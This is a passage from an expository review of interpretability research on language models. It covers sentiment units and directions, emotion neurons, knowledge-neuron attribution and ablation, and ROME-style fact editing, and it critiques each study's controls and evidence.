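These results refute the idea that the model keeps sentiment only in this unit, but they don't show that the unit is unimportant. Comparing one unit with 100 is unfair, and many single units were poor predictors, although a few came close to the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the classifier after each deletion, which let it shift its weights to the remaining units, but the LSTM couldn't adjust in this way. Their experiment measures what an outside classifier needs to read sentiment, not what the model uses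 when it writes. Neither team zeroed the unit during writing to see whether the reviews lost their sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the final state depends heavily on the last few words. When they appended "Wonderful" to every Treebank test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text still scored 89.13%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%.

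### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

In transformers, there is better evidence for a sentiment direction in the residual stream than for a single sentiment neuron. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective in prompts like "I thought this movie was great, I loved it" and negative versions of them. They then used five methods to find the direction that best separated positive from negative. The simplest method subtracted the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. None of them was concentrated in a few coordinates, whereas the LSTM's sentiment unit is a direction that happens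 to coincide with a single coordinate.

To test whether the model uses the direction, they patched only the part of the residual stream that lies along it. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *x* is the stream on one prompt and *x*′ is the stream on a prompt with the opposite sentiment, the patched stream is

*x* − (*x* · *d*)*d* + (*x*′ · *d*)*d*

In Pythia-1.4B, this reversed the model's preference between positive and negative answers on all the simple film prompts and on 53.5% of pairs of real phrases from the Treebank. A random direction reversed the preference on none of the prompts and 0.6% of the pairs.

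The 53.5% comes from a method that learns the direction by maximising the effect of patching, which carries a risk of overfitting. But it learned the direction on the simple prompts, so its success on real reviews is evidence against overfitting. The other four methods found directions that reversed only 12% to 17% of the Treebank pairs.

The researchers also took Treebank reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and deleted the component along the direction *d* at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so the model must collect some of a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%, but this is a weak comparison, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions captures almost none of the difference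 between two prompts. Deleting the component along *d* left the rest of the system unchanged, unlike Donnelly and Roegiest's test, so the result does show that the model relies on this direction. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) replicated the findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

The direction affects text generation as well as classification. In the 2023 study, researchers had the smallest GPT-2 model continue a very positive film review while they subtracted multiples of the direction from its first-layer residual stream. Larger multiples made the continuations more negative.

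Individual MLP neurons contribute to this direction. In the smallest GPT-2, the output vectors of a few neurons align unusually closely with it, and Tigges and colleagues looked at the text that activates some of them. One neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". A neuron in layer 6 activates on "but" after "not bad", and another in the same layer activates on phrases like "on the other hand" when they follow something negative. Each seems to adjust the sentiment in one kind of sentence. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, but they are consistent with many narrow neurons writing to one shared direction. The nearest transformer counterpart to the 2017 unit is a RoBERTa neuron that predicts the labels of film reviews, discussed later with the skill neurons.

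### Emotion neurons in current models

Researchers have since looked for neurons that stand for particular emotions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, ran two Llama 3.1 models on synthetic dialogues, each of which expressed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on each emotion, scaled the six rates so that they summed to one, and computed the entropy

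*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

A neuron equally active on all six emotions has an entropy of log 6 (about 1.79), and one active on only one emotion has an entropy of 0. The researchers labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as emotion neurons.

When Lee and colleagues switched off the disgust neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96% to 37%. Switching off the happiness neurons had almost no effect on recognising happiness, and switching off the anger neurons slightly improved the recognition of anger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, switching off the disgust neurons made no noticeable difference, but switching off the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate where accuracy did not fall much.

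A later study of the same 8-billion-parameter model, *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), got a different result. It also chose the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but used a different set of dialogues. Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust. The researchers then designed an "adaptive" method that weakens neurons instead of zeroing them, and this lowered accuracy for every emotion by 8 to 14 points. However, the method strengthens the intervention whenever accuracy on a development set fails to fall. With enough such tuning, intervening on many sets of unrelated neurons might also lower accuracy, so the drop is weak evidence that these particular neurons matter.

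Part of the trouble may be that the entropy score ignores how often a neuron activates. A neuron that activates only once in the whole dataset gets the best possible score, an entropy of 0, unless the researcher filters out such neurons.

In the best-controlled study so far, *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared entropy with three alternatives. They tested three models that take speech as input: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They ranked MLP neurons by how often the gate was positive for each emotion, using only recordings that the model had classified correctly. They then zeroed the top 0.5% for one emotion and measured accuracy on new recordings of that emotion and the others. As a control, they zeroed five random sets of the same size.

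The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over three datasets. Each range covers the three models.

| How they chose the neurons | Targeted emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Most often active on the emotion | −34.6 to +0.3 | −35.3 to −0.6 |
| Lowest entropy | −6.5 to +1.0 | −1.9 to 0.0 |
| Furthest from the neuron's average over all emotions | −15.2 to −13.1 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
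| Largest lead over the second-highest emotion | −14.6 to −11.7 | +0.4 to +1.8 |
| At random | −0.5 to +0.3 | not applicable |

Neurons that were very active on an emotion were either unimportant or important for everything. Selecting neurons by low entropy mostly failed to find ones that mattered. In all three models, the two methods based on differences found sets that were influential and fairly specific to one emotion. This specificity is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because the comparison with other emotions rules out general damage to the model's ability to do the task. The random sets were not matched by layer, although Zhao and colleagues found similar results with layer-matched sets in pilot tests.

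Amplifying the same neurons had a smaller effect, raising accuracy on the targeted emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points and lowering it on the others by less than one point. The neurons are therefore partly necessary for recognising an emotion, but there is less evidence that they are sufficient.

### Recognising sentiment and expressing it

Like a "Paris neuron", a sentiment neuron can respond to what the model reads or influence what it writes. The 2017 unit did both. The LSTM's only task was to continue a review. A review that has been angry so far will probably stay angry, so a record of past sentiment also helped predict the next words. A chatbot that replies calmly to a furious customer has to separate the sentiment it reads from the sentiment it writes.

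The studies by Lee, Zheng and Zhao all asked a model to name an emotion, so they don't fully separate detecting an emotion from producing its label. Zeroing a "disgust neuron" might stop the model from detecting disgust, or it might only make the model less likely to answer "disgust". In the second case, accuracy on other emotions should rise slightly, because the model would answer "disgust" by mistake less often. Accuracy did rise this way in all three audio models for the neurons that Zhao and colleagues chose by the gap between their highest and second-highest emotions. The study shuffled the numbering of the answer options, so the neurons can't simply have promoted one number, but they could still have promoted one label.

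Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a model expresses emotion instead. They gave Llama-3.2-3B short descriptions of events and told it to reply in a given emotion regardless of the event, such as angrily to news of a successful product launch. From these runs they computed a direction for each emotion in each layer. They then ranked the MLP neurons by how much each one added along that direction, which is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the direction.

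Zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the residual stream, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing up to 128 per layer reduced it only slightly more. However, the researchers measured strength along the same directions they had used to choose the neurons. Removing the neurons that add most to a direction almost inevitably reduces the total along it, whether or not the reply changes, so the result is weaker evidence for a very small set of emotion neurons than it may seem.

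The researchers then tested the replies themselves. Without instructing the model to express an emotion, they raised the activity of about 560 neurons and attention heads to levels typical of the target emotion. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, rated 99.65% of the replies as having the intended tone, compared with 91.22% when the researchers instead added the emotion directions to the residual stream. These components can set the emotion of a reply, but because they include attention heads, the result doesn't show how much the neurons can do alone.

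## Knowledge neurons: how they are found and what happens when they are changed

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked whether a handful of MLP neurons could account for a model's knowledge of a single fact, such as the capital of Ireland. They define knowledge neurons as the neurons that express a relational fact, written (head, relation, tail), as in (Ireland, capital, Dublin). In practice, a neuron counts as one if it passes their selection procedure, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer. They also hypothesised that MLP layers store facts, following the key-value reading of these layers. Later researchers dispute this hypothesis.

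### Finding the neurons for one fact

Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the blank.
2. Give each neuron an attribution score for the answer "Dublin", using integrated gradients with 20 steps.
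3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on this prompt.
4. Repeat these steps with other phrasings of the same fact. The dataset has between eight and nine per relation on average.
5. Keep only the neurons that passed step 3 on more than 70% of the phrasings. If this leaves an average of fewer than two or more than five neurons per fact for the relation, move the 70% up or down in steps of five points until the average is between two and five.

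The last two steps are meant to remove neurons that help with grammar or with particular words. Those neurons should differ between phrasings, while neurons that express the fact should recur. However, the answer to every phrasing is a city, so a neuron that promotes city names in general could also remain.

For the capital of Ireland, the procedure selected two neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Across all 27,738 facts, it selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. Step 5 adjusts the threshold until this average falls in the chosen range, so the average does not show how many neurons a fact needs.

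### What the attribution score measures

Let *a* be a neuron's activation on the prompt, and let *P*(*u*) be the probability of "Dublin" when a researcher sets that neuron to *u* and leaves everything else alone. Integrated gradients multiplies the activation by the average gradient along the path from 0 to *a*:

score = *a* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*a*) dα

With 20 steps, the estimate is

score ≈ (*a* / 20) × [*P*′(*a*/20) + *P*′(2*a*/20) + … + *P*′(*a*)]

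The exact integral has a simple value. Substituting *u* = α*a* turns it into the integral of *P*′(*u*) from 0 to *a*, so

score = *P*(*a*) − *P*(0)

The score is the drop in the probability of "Dublin" when only this neuron is set to zero. If the probability is normally 0.60 and falls to 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. Zeroing the neuron gives the same number in one run, so the formula as printed has no advantage over direct ablation.

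The method saves time only if it scales many neurons at once, because a single backward pass then gives the gradients for all of them. Dai and colleagues seem to have done this, since they report needing 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations (36,864 × 20 × 9). That is roughly 500,000 per second, far too many for the graphics cards they used. Scaling a whole layer together takes only 2,160 (12 × 20 × 9).

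If a layer's neurons are scaled together, their scores add up to the fall in probability when the whole layer goes to zero at the blank. A single score no longer equals the effect of zeroing that neuron. Suppose two neurons, both with an activation of 1, can each give "Dublin" a probability of 0.8 without the other:

*P* = 0.8 × (*a* + *b* − *ab*)

Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, so the printed formula gives both a score of 0. When both rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 0.8 × (1 − α), which averages 0.4, so joint scaling gives each neuron a score of 0.4. Joint scaling is therefore useful for finding neurons that back each other up, but a high score doesn't guarantee that zeroing a neuron alone will have a large effect.

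*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. In a replication on 20 prompts, zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons in one layer raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

### Zeroing and doubling knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues compared the knowledge neurons they found with a baseline that scored each neuron by its activation and otherwise followed the same steps. The baseline selected an average of 3.96 neurons per fact, about as many as their method did.

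| | Integrated gradients | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The last two rows are relative changes in probability, not percentage points. A fall of 29.03% lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, or one of 0.010 to 0.007. The averages don't show how many answers changed.

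The comparison shows that a strongly active neuron often has little effect on the answer. It is weaker evidence that the procedure finds neurons specific to a fact, because the procedure chose those neurons for their estimated effect on this same probability. The small overlap between neurons found for different relations is better evidence. But two facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons, and those shared neurons can hardly distinguish Dublin from another capital.

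The open-source project *knowledge neurons* repeated the zeroing and doubling experiments on a version of BERT-base that ignores capitalization. The results were similar, although zeroing had a slightly larger effect on supposedly unrelated facts than in the original experiments. According to the repository's documentation, this may be because some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact in other words.

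Dai and colleagues also tested whether the neurons respond to text outside the original dataset. They collected web passages that mentioned both the head and the tail of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the tail. The average activation of the fact's neurons was 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages chosen only for containing the head and −0.018 on random ones. For neurons selected by the activation baseline, the averages differed little across the three groups, ranging from 2.2 to 2.5.

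The wording of a passage mattered as well. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 6.36 on a passage that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. (Some of the paper's other averages are as low as −0.59. A GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so these figures are probably the neurons' inputs to the GELU rather than their activations.)

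These results suggest that the neurons respond to the relation and not only to the two names. However, the missing word was always the tail of a fact in the first group of passages and a random word in the second. A neuron that becomes active whenever the model needs a place name would also produce much of the difference. A fairer control would mask the names of other capitals in sentences about other countries.

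### Rewriting a fact and erasing a relation

The researchers then changed the neurons' output vectors permanently. To replace "Dublin" with another city, they first discarded any neuron that served 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. From the output vector of each remaining neuron, they subtracted the word vector for "Dublin" and added eight times the vector for the new city:

*v*(new) = *v* − **t** + 8**t**′

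The test covered ten facts from each of 34 relations. After the edit, the model stopped giving its original answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

They judged the side effects to be small based on perplexity, which rises when the model gives the right answers lower probabilities. Even edits to random neurons raised perplexity, by 10.1 on facts with the same relation and by 4.3 on others.

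A success rate of 34.4% from editing about four neurons is substantial, but it doesn't establish that those neurons stored the old fact. The edit makes each neuron promote the new city whenever it is active. A random neuron is usually almost inactive at the blank, so changing its output vector does little. The edit might work equally well on any neurons that are strongly active on this prompt and few others, whatever they did before. A control using neurons matched for activation would have tested this.

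In a second trial, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations that might reveal personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero. The table shows perplexity before and after this change.

| Erased relation | On the erased relation | On other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
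| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation but by only 1% to 10% on the others, so the neurons were fairly specific to a relation. But "erasing" overstates the effect. For citizenship, perplexity rose from 28 to 38.3, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38.3, so most of what the model knew remained. For birthplaces and occupations, the typical probability was below 1 in 1,000 before the researchers changed anything, so there was little knowledge to remove.

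### Facts across languages, and neurons that back each other up

A model that can produce the same fact in two languages could use the same neurons for both. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such neurons in the multilingual models m-BERT and m-GPT. They adapted integrated gradients by starting the path from the neuron's activation when one word of the prompt was hidden, rather than from zero, and repeated this for every word. They set a separate threshold for each language because scores tend to be higher in some languages than in others. They called the neurons that passed the thresholds for both English and Chinese "language-independent knowledge neurons". Most of these were in the last one or two layers.

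For a control, they measured the effect of the same intervention on a random fact of a different type. Their success score is

score = (change on the target fact / change on the other fact) when amplifying + the same ratio when suppressing

Neurons that affected both facts equally would therefore score 2. On English facts, their method scored only slightly higher than that of Dai and colleagues, with 4.0 against 3.9 in m-BERT and 5.6 against 5.2 in m-GPT. The gain was larger on Chinese facts, with 10.3 against 5.6 in m-BERT and 7.9 against 5.4 in m-GPT.

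They also tested whether a change carried over between languages. On the Chinese data, the language-independent neurons scored 7.2 in m-BERT and 8.9 in m-GPT. Neurons located in one language and tested in the other scored about 2.3, so their effect was barely specific to the fact. On the English data, the language-independent neurons scored only 2.4 and 2.5, but changing the two languages' neurons one after the other gave scores of 3.8 and 4.3. The evidence for shared neurons is much stronger in the Chinese data than in the English data.

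The same paper introduces "degenerate knowledge neurons", which can substitute for one another. The name comes from biology, where different structures can perform the same function. Chen and colleagues zeroed a fact's knowledge neurons one at a time and selected those that had little effect alone. They then zeroed these neurons in pairs, and counted a pair as degenerate if the probability of the right answer fell sharply. They tested only pairs because the number of possible subsets doubles with each added neuron. They also found such pairs in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2, so the cause can't be that a multilingual model learns each fact once per language.

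These pairs behave like the two neurons in the example above, which had no effect alone but a large one together. Such pairs are a likely source of the compensation that makes single-neuron ablations hard to interpret. But because the model's output isn't linear, two neurons with small separate effects can also have a large joint effect even if neither contains the whole fact. A comparison with random pairs would have shown how often this happens.

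Chen and colleagues used the degenerate neurons to check facts. They gave the model a true or false statement, averaged the activations of neurons they had found using other facts with the same relation, and accepted the statement if the average exceeded a threshold. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements accepted, was between 0.42 and 0.67. Accepting every statement would score 0.67 if true and false statements were equally common. They report an improvement of 167,150% in one setting, but the baseline in that setting, asking the model directly, scored 0.0004.

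### Models with 7 billion parameters

Researchers still use the original attribution method. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find and strengthen neurons associated with a model's knowledge of social bias. But the original method assumes a one-word answer and doesn't correct for neurons that score highly on almost every question.

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, addressed both problems. They mainly studied Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 gated MLP neurons. To handle long answers, they made each question multiple-choice, so the model only had to produce a letter. They used three prompt templates and shuffled the options to avoid selecting neurons that favour one letter.

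They then computed integrated gradients for each neuron's linear input, *w* · *x* in the notation used earlier, and multiplied the score by a second factor:

log(number of questions / (number of questions on which the neuron passes the threshold + 1))

With 552 questions, this factor is about eight times as large for a neuron that passes on one question as for one that passes on half of them. Finally, they removed neurons that passed on more than 30% of questions. Many of these promoted option letters, punctuation or common words like "and". This left 12.9 neurons per question on school subjects such as biology and physics, and 15.2 on factual questions in six languages.

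The researchers zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and divided the average change in the right answer's probability by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons matter no more for their own question than for unrelated ones. The table gives this ratio for zeroing and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong.

| How they chose the neurons | Ratio, subjects | Ratio, languages | Answers switched, subjects | Answers switched, languages |
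|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Adapted method of Dai and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| Query-relevant method | 5.6 | 36.0 | 18.2% | 24.8% |

For questions on school subjects, the adapted version of the original method found neurons that mattered no more for their own question than for unrelated ones. Correcting for common neurons made a large difference, and experiments on Mistral-7B gave similar results. But zeroing the selected neurons left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in this respect. For the language questions, the ratio of 36.0 may also exaggerate how specific the neurons are to a fact. If the unrelated questions were in other languages, neurons that help the model read or write Arabic would score well without containing any fact about a particular person or company.

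Neurons for different subjects, such as biology, physics and geography, overlapped by 35% to 49%, compared with 2% to 13% for different languages. The method therefore finds neurons that are relevant to a question but often not unique to its subject.

### Neurons that write an answer and neurons that activate them

Gradients require several forward and backward passes for each layer. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score that uses a single forward pass. If *x* is the residual stream before a neuron adds its contribution *av*, the neuron's score for the right answer is

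log *p*(answer | *x* + *av*) − log *p*(answer | *x*)

Both probabilities come from multiplying the vector directly by the model's token vectors, as though no later layers existed, so this score measures only direct effects. Unlike a list of the tokens an output vector promotes, the score depends on what the stream already contains.

They tested GPT2-large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, using only questions where the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. For each question, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons. The average probability of the right answer fell from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Their score outperformed seven other single-pass scores, including activation size and the rank of the answer among the tokens that a neuron promotes. They did not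 compare it with integrated gradients.

Yu and Ananiadou call these "value neurons", because they directly raise the answer's logit. They then looked for "query neurons", which act earlier and help activate the value neurons. A neuron gets a high query score if the vector it adds to the residual stream has a large dot product with a value neuron's input weights. Few query neurons promoted recognisable tokens, so a researcher who looked only at output vectors would have missed most of them.

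Removing larger sets of value neurons or query neurons made the right answer much less likely. Zeroing 100 MLP value neurons and 200 attention units (dimensions inside attention heads, which the paper also calls neurons) per question lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing an equal number of random units lowered it by 0.14%. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons lowered it by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons.

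These effects are far larger than those in BERT, but the researchers chose the neurons separately for each question, knowing the right answer. These 300 neurons may also matter for many other answers, which the random control doesn't rule out. Some clearly do. In GPT2-large, 27.6% of the value neurons were among the top 300 for more than half the questions of the same type, and in Llama-7B 14.1% were.

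The results also suggest that a search limited to MLP neurons misses much of the mechanism. When the answer was a language, GPT2-large's attention layers contributed 7.46 by the same log-probability score, while its MLP layers contributed 0.63. When the answer was a number, the MLP layers contributed more, with 4.70 compared to 2.75 for the attention layers.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) narrows the search to a single MLP neuron, an "entity cell", that stands for a person or thing rather than for one fact about it. The method gives the model many templated prompts about the same entity, ranks neurons by how consistently they respond, and takes the top one. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's cell made the model forget facts about that entity. Activating the cell was often enough to make the model recall such facts, and worked better than activating another entity's cell.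 Most knowledge-neuron studies lack this kind of two-way test. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

### Knowledge neurons for objects in images

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) extended the idea to MiniGPT-4, a model that describes pictures. MiniGPT-4 converts an image into vectors and feeds them to Llama-2-7B alongside the text. To find neurons for "bear", the researchers edited the bear out of a photograph and compared the model's activations on the two versions. They kept MLP neurons whose activation at some part of the image was much higher with the bear present. They then filtered these neurons by multiplying each one's activation by the gradient of the logit for "bear" in the caption.

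Sato and Takagi tested 30 kinds of object with three images each. They added random noise to the neurons' activations instead of zeroing them, then counted how often the object disappeared from the caption and how often objects in other images remained. For comparison, they selected sets of neurons of the same size with two earlier methods, one by Schwettmann and colleagues and one by Pan and colleagues.

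| Method | Target object disappeared | Other objects remained |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 74.6% | 37.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Sato and Takagi | 77.1% | 69.6% |

Only the new method did well on both measures. In one caption, the noise replaced a brown bear on a rocky outcrop with "a large, dark-haired man" in the same place. But about 30% of the captions for other images also lost their object.

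The noise was also extremely strong. Sato and Takagi multiplied standard normal noise by 40, 80 or 120, whereas they selected neurons using activation-difference thresholds of about 1 to 2.5. Some captions broke down. For an image of a woman holding a pizza, the caption repeated "cut up" until it reached the length limit. The comparison between methods is fair because all three received the same noise, but activations this far from normal make it hard to tell whether the model lost its knowledge of the object or only its ability to describe the image. Replacing the activations with those from the edited photograph, which they had already computed, would have disturbed the model less.

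## Whether knowledge neurons store facts

The experiments on knowledge neurons support a broader view, which Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, call the knowledge neuron thesis. It holds that a language model recalls facts from its MLP weights much as a key-value memory would, and that researchers can trace each fact to a handful of neurons. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

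1. A few MLP neurons do most to make the model state a given fact.
2. These neurons are specific to that fact.
3. Changing them changes what the model says about it.
4. Therefore, the model stores the fact in these neurons.

Critics have challenged all three premises. They also dispute that the conclusion follows from them, because a neuron can influence whether a model states a fact without holding any information about it.

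### Which neurons contribute to a fact

In BERT, zeroing the roughly four knowledge neurons for a fact lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average. This is a large effect for so few neurons, but most of the probability remained, so other parts of the model must contribute a lot.

A fact may not have one fixed set of neurons either. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) argues that facts are spread over many neurons and that different questions about the same fact can activate different neurons. The original selection procedure tends to hide this variation because it discards neurons that appear for only a few phrasings.

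*Darkness Visible* found evidence against the second premise when it applied the original attribution method to the last MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Many of the top neurons promote common words such as "the". Zeroing the top 20 neurons made the right answer more likely on 17 of the prompts, and copying their activations from one country's prompt to another's did not transfer the capital in any of five attempts. The paper compares these neurons to highway signs because they affect the model's answer without containing it.

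This result comes from one layer of one small model, and the paper leaves open whether it holds for BERT. The paper also ranked neurons separately for each prompt, without checking which recurred across phrasings. That check would probably not have removed the eight neurons, since a neuron that scores highly for nearly every fact will also score highly for every phrasing of one fact. Discarding neurons common to many questions is a better remedy, and it made the selected neurons much more specific in Llama-2-7B.

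### Neurons for "this" and "these"

Niu and colleagues asked whether the method finds facts in particular or any regularity that makes a word likely. They tested it on the English rule that a determiner must agree with its noun in number, as in "this horse" and "these horses". They extracted 283 determiner-noun combinations from 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They then put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for neurons that contributed to predicting the determiner.

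The search identified one neuron in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those". It identified another, in layer 10, for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". (A table in the paper's appendix gives 88% and 81%.) It did not identify the layer 9 neuron for singular determiners or the layer 10 neuron for plural ones.

Zeroing the plural neuron made "two", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular modifiers more likely, even though the search for the neuron had used only the four demonstratives. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule itself. The evidence fits that reading, although a model trained to predict text could be expected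 to treat the two alike.

By several measures, the grammar neurons were as localised as the knowledge neurons. Before any threshold adjustment, the search found an average of 1.86 neurons for this grammatical pattern. For six factual relations, the averages ranged from 0.17 for a person's field of work to 10.46 for the instrument a musician plays. Both kinds of neuron were mostly in BERT's top layers.

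These results weaken the case that knowledge neurons store facts, because passing the search is not a sign of factual knowledge. A neuron might pass the search for "Dublin" simply because "Dublin" often appears near "Ireland". The results don't refute the thesis, since a model could store facts and grammar in the same way.

### Large shifts in probability, few changed answers

Judging from Niu and colleagues' figures, editing the two grammar neurons made "this" about four times as likely and "these" 55% less likely. But BERT still preferred the grammatical determiner in 94.8% of the sentence pairs, down from 100%. In three similar tests, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 points. BERT probably preferred the right determiner by a wide margin before the edit, so a neuron could have a large effect on the probabilities without reversing many answers.

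Edits to knowledge neurons have a mixed record with facts too. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues on two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J. On two datasets, the edits succeeded in 22.5% and 47.9% of cases in T5-XL, and in 11.3% and 1.7% in GPT-J. Dai and colleagues' own edits to BERT succeeded about a third of the time, and they presented them only as a proof of concept. The third premise therefore holds for probabilities, but often not for the answers themselves.

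### Edits that work only in the wording used

A different method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), is much more reliable. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022. ROME changes the output vectors of a whole MLP layer. It adds some multiple of a single vector **u** to the output vector of each neuron *i*:

*v*ᵢ(new) = *v*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ**u**

The method chooses the numbers *c*ᵢ so that the additions reinforce one another when the model processes the subject of the edited fact, such as "Canada", and nearly cancel on other text. The vector **u** then makes the model more likely to give the new answer. ROME's success is therefore evidence about MLP layers, but not about small sets of neurons.

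Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits carry over to other ways of stating the same fact. After they edited GPT-2 XL to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The table shows how often edits succeeded in the original wording and in a related one.

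| Edited relation | Related wording | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, related | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Occupation ("is a linguist") | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |
| Capital of | Reversed | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Capital | Reversed | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |

Niu and colleagues argue from this that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. On their view, anyone who knows that Rome is the capital of Canada must also accept that Canada's capital is Rome.

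The failures are good evidence that ROME doesn't replace everything the model has learned about a fact. They are weaker evidence about where the original fact is stored. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, perhaps both in MLP layers, and then an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. Whether two separate records count as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined.

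ROME-like edits can also change too much. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that such methods depend too heavily on the subject of a fact and too little on the relation, so an edited model may give the new answer to other questions about the same subject. The paper proposes editing only the individual neurons with the highest contribution scores.

### Where tracing locates a fact and where editing works

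Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using causal tracing, a form of patching. In a normal run on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. A researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. The tracing effect is how much this raises the probability of "Seattle".

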